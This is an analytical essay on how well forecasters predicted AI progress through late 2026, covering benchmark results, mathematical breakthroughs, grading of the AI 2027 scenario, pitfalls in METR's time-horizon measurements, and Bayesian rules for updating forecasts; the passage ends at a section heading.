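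*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about progress than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, but by his account the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. The outcomes of his other three formal forecasts were within his intervals or seemed likely to end there. One of those forecasts, a time horizon of six hours at the end of 2026, was about twice the panel's median.

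Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and both probably apply to other people. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged the early part of the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because in both cases the odds of solving a problem roughly double. Someone who sees a score rise by two points in a year and expects two more the next year will make a forecast that is far too low.

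### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about research mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved a third, the Riemann hypothesis, working with internal versions of the company's Claude model.

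In December 2024, Grace surveyed AI researchers for the fourth time. More than a thousand took part, and their median forecast was that AI would solve problems of this kind in about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

The survey asks when AI could feasibly solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and its questions have stayed almost identical from year to year, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. That point comes before the first solution, so the researchers' error was if anything slightly more than 28 years. By October 2026, on Todd's count, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, which matters if the plural "problems" is taken to require more than one solution.

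There are reasons to doubt that 2054 is the considered view of a thousand people. The organisers show each task to a random fraction of respondents, so well under a thousand answered this question. Those who did were experts in machine learning, but not necessarily in mathematics. In the 2023 survey the answer was 27 years, or 2050, so the expected date moved four years later after a year of rapid progress. This fits Alexander's suggestion that many respondents choose a number of years rather than a date.

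The panel was much closer, partly because its question was easier to satisfy, requiring AI only to solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert thought this 10% likely by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts' 10% forecast gives the result a surprisal of about 3.3 bits, compared with 3.8 bits for Todd's forecast of 7% by the end of 2027. The experts disagreed widely, however. A quarter of them thought the chance by 2030 was at least 50%, and another quarter thought it was 10% or less.

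Todd writes that almost nobody predicted the progress in mathematics. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as an exception, and recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Some less famous forecasters also did fairly well. isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus users *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and in November 2025 the 230 people who had answered gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one before people did. That made the outcome a mild surprise of 1.4 bits. In July 2025 the small play-money market *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 55% chance to the years from 2025 to 2029. Neither forecast was specific to 2026, and the Metaculus question set no early date at all, but they show that people who follow such questions thought a solution this decade was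 possible.

Forecasters predicted a later date on a stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. Journals can take years to review a major proof, which may explain part of the difference.

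Todd had expected AI to do much better on hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, than on problems that need a new idea, and some gap remains. The creators of FrontierMath also maintain a list of problems that no mathematician had solved. A lecture paper, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), reports that by the autumn of 2026, when the best models had nearly saturated the main FrontierMath test, AI alone had solved five of the 49 problems on this list and people working with AI had solved another five. The problems classed as more important were not clearly harder for AI. Six of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems had been solved, as had two of the nine classed as major advances or breakthroughs.

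### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-documented forecast of very rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming at the leading company in 2027 and becomes superhuman at everything by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, compared its quantitative predictions with what happened. They estimated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

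They found that overall progress in 2025 was about 0.65 times as fast as the scenario predicted. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 0.75, and Todd cites a later estimate of 0.7 to 0.9. At a pace of 0.75, the world would have been four or five months behind the scenario by October 2026, eighteen months after it was published.

The average covers very different results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
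- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the scenario was well behind events, with $38 billion for the largest company, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the creators had published, because that curve contained an error.

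The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean was 0.75 and the median 0.84, but they consider this a worse guide. They graded their own work, but they published every prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet, so others can check them.

*AI 2027* is a single story without probabilities, so we can't calculate a surprisal for it as a whole. Todd points out that it described what its writers thought was the most likely course of events, and that their median dates were later. A forecaster who thinks progress could take much longer than expected, but not much less time, will have a median later than the most likely date. Scoring the scenario as a median forecast therefore makes its writers look more overconfident than they were.

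Leaders of AI companies have made bolder predictions with less detail. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from autumn 2025, makes this prediction testable. Such a system should be able to do essentially all AI research without human help, most remote scientific work at a typical company, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do from home. The prediction will have failed if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

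Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. If Anthropic meant its prediction as a 50% chance, which the wording leaves unclear, failure would have a surprisal of only one bit for Anthropic, while success would have a surprisal of about four bits for Redwood Research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that powerful AI would be able to prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and that part of the description has arguably come true already. But his description also required it to write extremely good novels and to work for weeks without supervision, at a level beyond the most capable people.

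Since Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, Redwood Research worked out what progress Anthropic's forecast would require along the way. By March 2026 AI would need to succeed at most engineering tasks that take a company's own engineers a day, and by June at most of those that take two weeks. Redwood Research suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon to estimate performance on such tasks. METR's February estimate of 12 hours, which was very uncertain, then corresponds to six hours, not far from a working day. The schedule required a tenfold increase in task length between March and June. Progress has been faster than the long-run trend in time horizons, on which Redwood Research mainly based its scepticism. That trend pointed to about 3 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR reported that figure in May.

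Amodei had also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025, and essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research concluded that the 90% prediction had not come true, though the answer depends on whose code one counts. It also considers the share of code a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's employees reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster at a time when it was probably writing most of their finished code.

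The leaders look worse in a small public record of famous predictions. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and marked four as wrong, including Amodei's about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only correct prediction was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The ledger collects the most publicized claims, which are unlikely to be the most careful, and it gives no credit to a prediction that comes true a few months late.

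Grades for vague predictions also depend heavily on the grader's judgment. *AI 2027* described the AIs of 2025 as working "more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage as fairly accurate, while the ledger listed Altman's similar claim as missed. Todd's assessment of company leaders is milder than the ledger's. He suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, people who assumed it would take six to eighteen would have done well. Allowing up to three times the stated period is generous, but it would still have been more accurate than forecasting the same event a decade away.

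### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He says superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic.

The AI Digest survey is the clearest exception. Its respondents were about right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They also predicted much faster progress on FrontierMath than Todd and most of the panel did. In January 2025 or earlier, they predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025, while in August 2025 Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026. So it was possible to forecast test scores well in this period, at least a year ahead.

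But the survey covered only 2025, and AI Digest's readers were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else making forecasts. Even they underestimated revenue that year. The largest surprises came in 2026, when the FrontierMath score went from about 40% to 94% and AI began to solve famous open problems. The same people might have underestimated that progress, and the outcomes of the survey's next edition should help settle whether they did.

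The evidence only partly supports Todd's ranking of the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters usually gave similar forecasts, and that when they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. But by the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected AI to reach the eight-hour time horizon two years earlier than experts did. The researchers in the December 2024 survey were also experts, and they made the largest error. How people came to make a forecast may matter more than which group they belong to. AI Digest's respondents chose to spend time on questions about the coming year, while the researchers answered a broad questionnaire about tasks that might be decades away.

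The choice of questions favours Todd's conclusion in two ways, the first of which is timing. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. Anyone who grades such forecasts in October will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if the forecasters were unbiased. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in AI revenue, which he thinks may be too high, was still open when he wrote. This weakens his claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress, though the forecasts that AI had already beaten by a wide margin, such as those for FrontierMath, were still too low.

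The second is that Todd concentrated on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where progress was fastest. AI Digest's respondents expected public concern about technology to reach 2%, but it barely rose. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and he agrees that they were right.

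## Could the measurement be at fault?

Forecasters can look more cautious than they were because of the choice of questions, an error in the figures they started from, or an error in the test that settled the question. They therefore need to check whether the surprise came from the measurement before changing their view of AI.

### Outdated starting figures

AI Digest's survey told respondents that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55%. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 reached 71.7%, and AI Digest took several weeks to update its reference figures. Epoch AI found that some of the respondents who predicted slow progress had reasoned from the old score. The median forecast of 88% was still too high, and it might have been even higher if all respondents had seen the new score.

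The outdated revenue figure had the opposite effect. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, but the correct figure was $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have led to a forecast of about $22 billion. The outcome was 1.9 times the actual forecast and 1.4 times the corrected one. If respondents simply multiplied the figure they saw, the old baseline explains about half the error, measured as a ratio.

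### Points and odds

Todd's forecasts were too low partly because scores rise slowly near 0%, even when ability improves steadily. They rise fastest in the middle and slow down again near 100%. The usual correction converts the fraction of problems solved, *p*, into log-odds:

log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 (from −3.89 to −3.18), as is a rise from 96% to 98%. A rise from 10% to 19% is a gain of 0.75. The table shows a model whose odds of solving a problem quadruple every year.

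| Year | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
| 1 | 8% | 6 |
| 2 | 25% | 17 |
| 3 | 57% | 32 |
| 4 | 84% | 27 |
| 5 | 95% | 11 |

A forecast that extended the first year's gain in a straight line would be far too low in years two and three, and by year five AI would seem to be stalling.

Converting scores to log-odds also makes the recent jump on FrontierMath look less abrupt. The rise from 41% to 94% in 2026 was about twice as fast as the earlier rise from 2% to 41% in percentage points per month, but only about a third faster in log-odds.

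The log-odds scale is partly a convention. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) examines the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. The index assumes that a model's score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, through the same S-shaped curve that underlies log-odds. Lewis points out that other curves fit benchmark data just as well but imply different gaps between models, though the ranking of models mostly stays the same. Log-odds are useful for avoiding gross errors near 0% and 100%, but a modest acceleration in log-odds, like the one on FrontierMath, could be a product of the chosen curve.

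### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have and smaller ones lack, and which often appear as a sharp jump in the score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produced many of these jumps.

Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per digit the score is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. A gradual improvement in accuracy per digit therefore looks like a sudden ability to add. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement looked much smoother.

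Later work suggests that metrics explain some jumps but not all. In 2024 Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with metrics that gave partial credit. In the same year Schaeffer and other colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers on offer.

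A jump caused by all-or-nothing scoring can still matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is usually useless. But a forecaster who had followed the partial-credit score would have had some warning.

### Agent setups, leaked tasks and faulty answer keys

A model's test score depends partly on its prompts, tools and computing budget. Better elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, can therefore raise a score without a new model. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on both (METR, 2026). GPT-4o's 50% time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 minutes in Inspect, while o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 minutes in Inspect. Both models did significantly better on the tasks in Vivaria, which METR attributes to slightly stronger elicitation.

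These differences are small compared with the error bars, and they nearly disappeared when METR repeated the comparison on a larger set of tasks. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR also tried the commercial programming agents Codex and Claude Code and found no significant advantage over its own setups. So elicitation alone is unlikely to explain a doubling of METR's time horizon, though it might explain a similar jump on a test whose organisers put less work into elicitation.

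Leaked tasks are another possible cause, since a model may have seen the solutions in training. METR (2026) checked for this in March by recalculating time horizons without the 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to about 7. The 12-hour estimate had made Cotra's January forecast look too low.

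Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the model was just very good at this type of task. If that is right, there was no leak, but about half a dozen tasks still added nearly five hours to the estimate. Without them, the new model would have beaten its predecessor's five hours by much less.

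Faulty answer keys usually lower scores by rejecting correct solutions. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. It doubts that these faults explain why the best score in 2025 stopped at 81%, because 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model. But faulty problems can make progress near the top of the scale look slower than it is. If a tenth of the problems were impossible to pass, the rise from 71.7% to 80.9% would have multiplied the odds of solving a sound problem by 2.3, rather than the 1.7 calculated from the raw scores. Faults can also raise a score if they let a model satisfy the scoring program without doing the task.

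### METR's revisions and error bars

In January, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision meant to fix such faults and add longer tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes.

| | Old version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
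| Of these, timed with real people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

The doubling time fell by a fifth, mainly because estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the new version, along with strong results from new models, among the reasons why Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, so it was reasonable for forecasters to respond to them. But the new tasks corrected the record of past progress and were not a sign that AI had sped up that winter.

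The estimates also depend on the curve METR fits to each model's results. In METR's formula, the chance that a model succeeds at a task taking people time *t* is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which pushes the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. METR showed how strong this effect is by replacing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The mistake METR corrected in March had a similar effect. A penalty on steep curves had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a fifth.

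METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. That possible increase is much larger than the gap between the 80% horizon METR reported in May and the expert panel's forecast for the whole year. Statisticians disagree even more widely. METR put the 80% horizon of what was probably Opus 4.5 at 42 minutes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gave about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR replied there that his own statistical model gave recent leading systems about twice METR's figures.

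Error bars are widest for the longest tasks. Under the old version, the upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and the new version reduced this to 2.3 times. A month later the upper end for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the estimate, because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours and the model could do most of the existing ones. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

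Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models and compared it with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern.

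### Are the human times wrong?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that people should stop using the chart altogether. He objects that the tasks are artificial, that many have public solutions, and above all that the human completion times are unreliable. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and used only about three successful attempts per task. It paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most testers could not expect to win. On some problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers.

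METR accepts several of these points. It writes that its human times are probably too long, because the testers lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also found that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the type of task and the people used for comparison. In January 2026, one of its main authors wrote that the core results stand but many people overstate their precision (METR, 2026).

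The usual reply to Witkin is that the trend matters more than the absolute times. If every human time is five times too long, every model's horizon is too, and the doubling time doesn't change. Witkin answers that the error may grow with the length of the task, since expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose the times were right for one-minute tasks, but the ten-hour tasks would take a real expert one hour. Measured growth from one minute to ten hours, about 9.2 doublings, would really be growth from one minute to one hour, or 5.9 doublings. Growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time would be about 205 days instead of 131.

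In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this objection in November by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so some corrections make AI look more capable. The public data did not allow a test of whether METR had used stronger testers on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. The trend has held up well against the criticisms people have been able to test, but the estimated horizons in hours have not.

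The objection about artificial tasks is harder to answer. Witkin notes that in the original study no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, extrapolating METR's chart gives a task length 33 times the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's figure. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, but better-than-predicted results on METR's tasks are still weak evidence about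 work that no program can score.

### What the question asked

Sometimes the AI result is sound and people have misread the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario best matched AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", and the institute first reported this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

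Experts might give that answer for different reasons. One might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone chooses it, and otherwise expect nobody to. Their forecasts are very different, but both give an expected vote share of 23%, so we can't calculate a surprisal from the published figure. After readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, the institute corrected its report and announcement within weeks.

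The options also affected the answers. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and respondents who expected less had no lower option. A researcher at the institute defended asking about the panel's later verdict, saying this lets the organisers reward accuracy on a question that no public statistic can settle.

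### Checks to make before updating

- Look up the best result on the day of the forecast, and compare it with the starting figure the forecaster used.
- Convert percentage scores to log-odds, and look for a partial-credit version of any all-or-nothing score.
- Find out whether the prompts, tools or computing budget changed along with the model.
- Compare results on public and private tasks, and look for an estimate of the error rate in the answer key.
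- If the test has a new version, use it to rescore the older models too.
- See whether the forecast lies inside the result's error bars.
- Read the exact question, including who or what settles it.

The same faults can hide real progress. A poor setup or a small computing budget lowers a model's score, and a nearly saturated test leaves little room for improvement. By August 2026 METR had published no time horizon for some of the newest models, including GPT-5.5, so its chart could be out of date. Forecasters who check for these faults only after a surprisingly high score will correct errors that exaggerate progress but miss those that hide it.

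## How far should one surprise move a forecast?

When a surprising result passes these checks, the forecaster still has to decide how far to move the forecast. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, the size of the change depends less on how surprising the result was than on how much more likely it was under some explanations than under others.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

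Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that time horizons double every 7 months and a 30% chance that they double every 4 months. After 12 months, the slower trend predicts 1.7 doublings (12/7) and the faster trend predicts 3.0 (12/4). The measured horizon has risen sevenfold, which is 2.8 doublings.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of the faster trend, F, once the result, D, is known:

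P(F | D) = P(D | F) × P(F) / P(D)

The same formula holds for the slower trend, S. Dividing one by the other removes P(D) and leaves the odds form:

P(F | D) / P(S | D) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(D | F) / P(D | S)]

After a result, the odds of the faster trend against the slower one are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the result under the faster trend divided by its probability under the slower trend.

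Neither trend predicts an exact figure, so the forecaster also has to judge how far a year's measured growth tends to stray from the trend. If the deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ doublings, then

likelihood ratio = exp( [(2.8 − 1.7)² − (2.8 − 3.0)²] / 2σ² )

With noise of 0.5 doublings, the likelihood ratio is about 10. The odds on the faster trend rise from 0.43 (0.3/0.7) to 4.3, which is a probability of 81%. With noise of 1.0 doublings, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.8, and the probability rises to 43%.

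A threshold five doublings beyond the new level is 35 months away on the slower trend and 20 months away on the faster one. The expected wait is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each trend.

| | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the faster trend | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | | 30% | 30.5 months |
| After it, with noise of 0.5 | 10 | 81% | 23 months |
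| After it, with noise of 1.0 | 1.8 | 43% | 28.5 months |

The forecaster doesn't think a wait of 23 months is especially likely, since she expects either 20 or 35. Her probability that the threshold will be reached within two years describes the change better, and it rises from 30% to 81% in the low-noise case.

METR's error bars suggest that the larger noise figure is more realistic for recent models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or about four standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.9 doublings. Growth is the difference between two such measurements, so its error can be even larger. The February estimate that made Cotra's forecast look too low was therefore fairly weak evidence of a faster trend on its own.

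The calculation also assumes that one of the two trends is right, because Bayes' rule can't favour a possibility that the forecaster left out.

### A jump or a faster trend?

The waits in the table shorten only because the forecaster has become more confident in the faster trend. But the result also leaves AI closer to the threshold than she had expected. If the threshold was 7.8 doublings away when the year began, she would have expected AI to reach it about 36 months after the year ended. After the sevenfold rise, five doublings remain, which she would expect to take 30.5 months under her old probabilities and 23 under her new ones (with noise of 0.5). So AI's higher level brings the expected date forward by about 5 months, and her greater confidence in the faster trend brings it forward by about 8 more.

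A surprise can also raise the level without changing the slope, for example if a company trains one unusually large model and then returns to its normal pace. The next table compares the possibilities, starting from a doubling time of 7 months.

| What happened | Wait for 5 doublings | Wait for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 35 months | 70 months |
| A one-off jump of one doubling | 28 months | 63 months |
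| Doubling every 4 months for a year, then every 7 | 26 months | 61 months |
| Doubling every 4 months from now on | 20 months | 40 months |

A jump brings every date forward by the same 7 months. A lasting increase in slope brings distant dates forward much more than near ones, so mistaking a jump for a faster trend causes the largest errors in long-range forecasts. The third row also deserves serious consideration. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that growth in 2024 and 2025 was an aberration. If that growth came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, it may slow once they can no longer expand that training so quickly.

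The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model behind METR's three-hour figure in May, shows how hard it is to recognise a jump when it happens. Anthropic tracks its models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two of Anthropic's estimates of the trend. If the growth rate changes at Opus 4.5, it rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it changes one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times, but that higher rate is based on little more than the difference between two models.

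Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the change would continue. Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days later, was back on the old trend line. That looks like evidence for a jump, but leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new class of models larger than the Opus series, so the two may not belong on the same trend line.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Mythos Preview alone can't easily explain a doubling. It gained roughly 8 index points in two months, when the old trend would have given 2.6. Adding the extra 5.4 points to an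 otherwise ordinary year makes that year about 1.35 times as fast as usual, near the bottom of METR's range.

Tom Davidson, who models how AI could speed up its own development, concludes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought and that AI is also approaching it more quickly.

The AI Futures Project used simulation to separate level from slope. Its forecasting model generates many possible futures. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the figure they inferred from METR's report. Discarding futures that don't match the evidence is a way of applying Bayes' rule. In the remaining futures, the median date was February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human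 researchers than do without it. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because in many of the futures that matched the November figure, the speed-up had been growing faster than the two figures together allowed.

### Several records from one model

A strong new model usually beats many forecasts at once. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". These results share a cause, as the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament did, so a forecaster can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios for the separate benchmarks.

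If *n* results all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as informative as this many independent results:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Suppose four benchmarks each show 2.8 doublings with noise of 1.0. If the results were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.8⁴, or about 10, and the probability of the faster trend would rise from 30% to 81%. With a correlation of 0.8, the four results count as only 4/3.4, or about 1.2, independent results, so the likelihood ratio is about 2 and the probability rises to only 46%. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would count as just 1.25 independent results and raise the probability to 47%.

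A forecaster can learn more from a later model, since there is no reason to expect a one-off jump to repeat. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt reasoned this way in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE means software engineering. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 exceeded his expectations, but he did not see this as much reason to change his forecast, because some models will always be larger jumps than others. He changed it when Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again.

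In the doubling-time example with noise of 0.5, a second year of sevenfold growth would raise the probability of the faster trend from 81% to 98%. If the second year instead brought 1.7 doublings, the probability would fall to 14%, less than half of what it was before the first year's result. However, successive models from the same company aren't fully independent evidence, because they share training methods and often build on the same earlier work.

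### Ordinary results are evidence too

Results that attract no attention should also move forecasts. In the example, the two trends predict 1.7 and 3.0 doublings. The halfway point is about a fivefold rise, and any smaller rise favours the slower trend. With noise of 0.5 doublings, a fourfold rise should cut the probability of the faster trend from 30% to 6%, even though it exceeds the slower trend's prediction.

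People who notice only striking results will skip that correction. If the slower trend is true and the noise is 1.0, about a quarter of years will still show more than a fivefold rise. Someone who counts only those years will grow more and more confident in a faster trend that doesn't exist.

The same thing happens across benchmarks. Suppose ten independent benchmarks, each with noise of 0.5, are equally likely to show the largest gain, and only the one that does makes the news. The reported benchmark should then show about 2.5 doublings under the slower trend and about 3.8 under the faster one. A report of 2.8 doublings would favour the slower trend, although the same figure from a benchmark chosen beforehand would be strong evidence for the faster one.

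Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects a bias like this in the response to METR's November report, calling people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". A less dramatic result appeared later that month from OpenAI, which had asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its best AI rather than an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. By Tadepalli's calculation, that corresponds to people working only about 1.3 times as fast, whereas some Anthropic staff polls had put the speed-up of employees' own work as high as 12-fold.

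#### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

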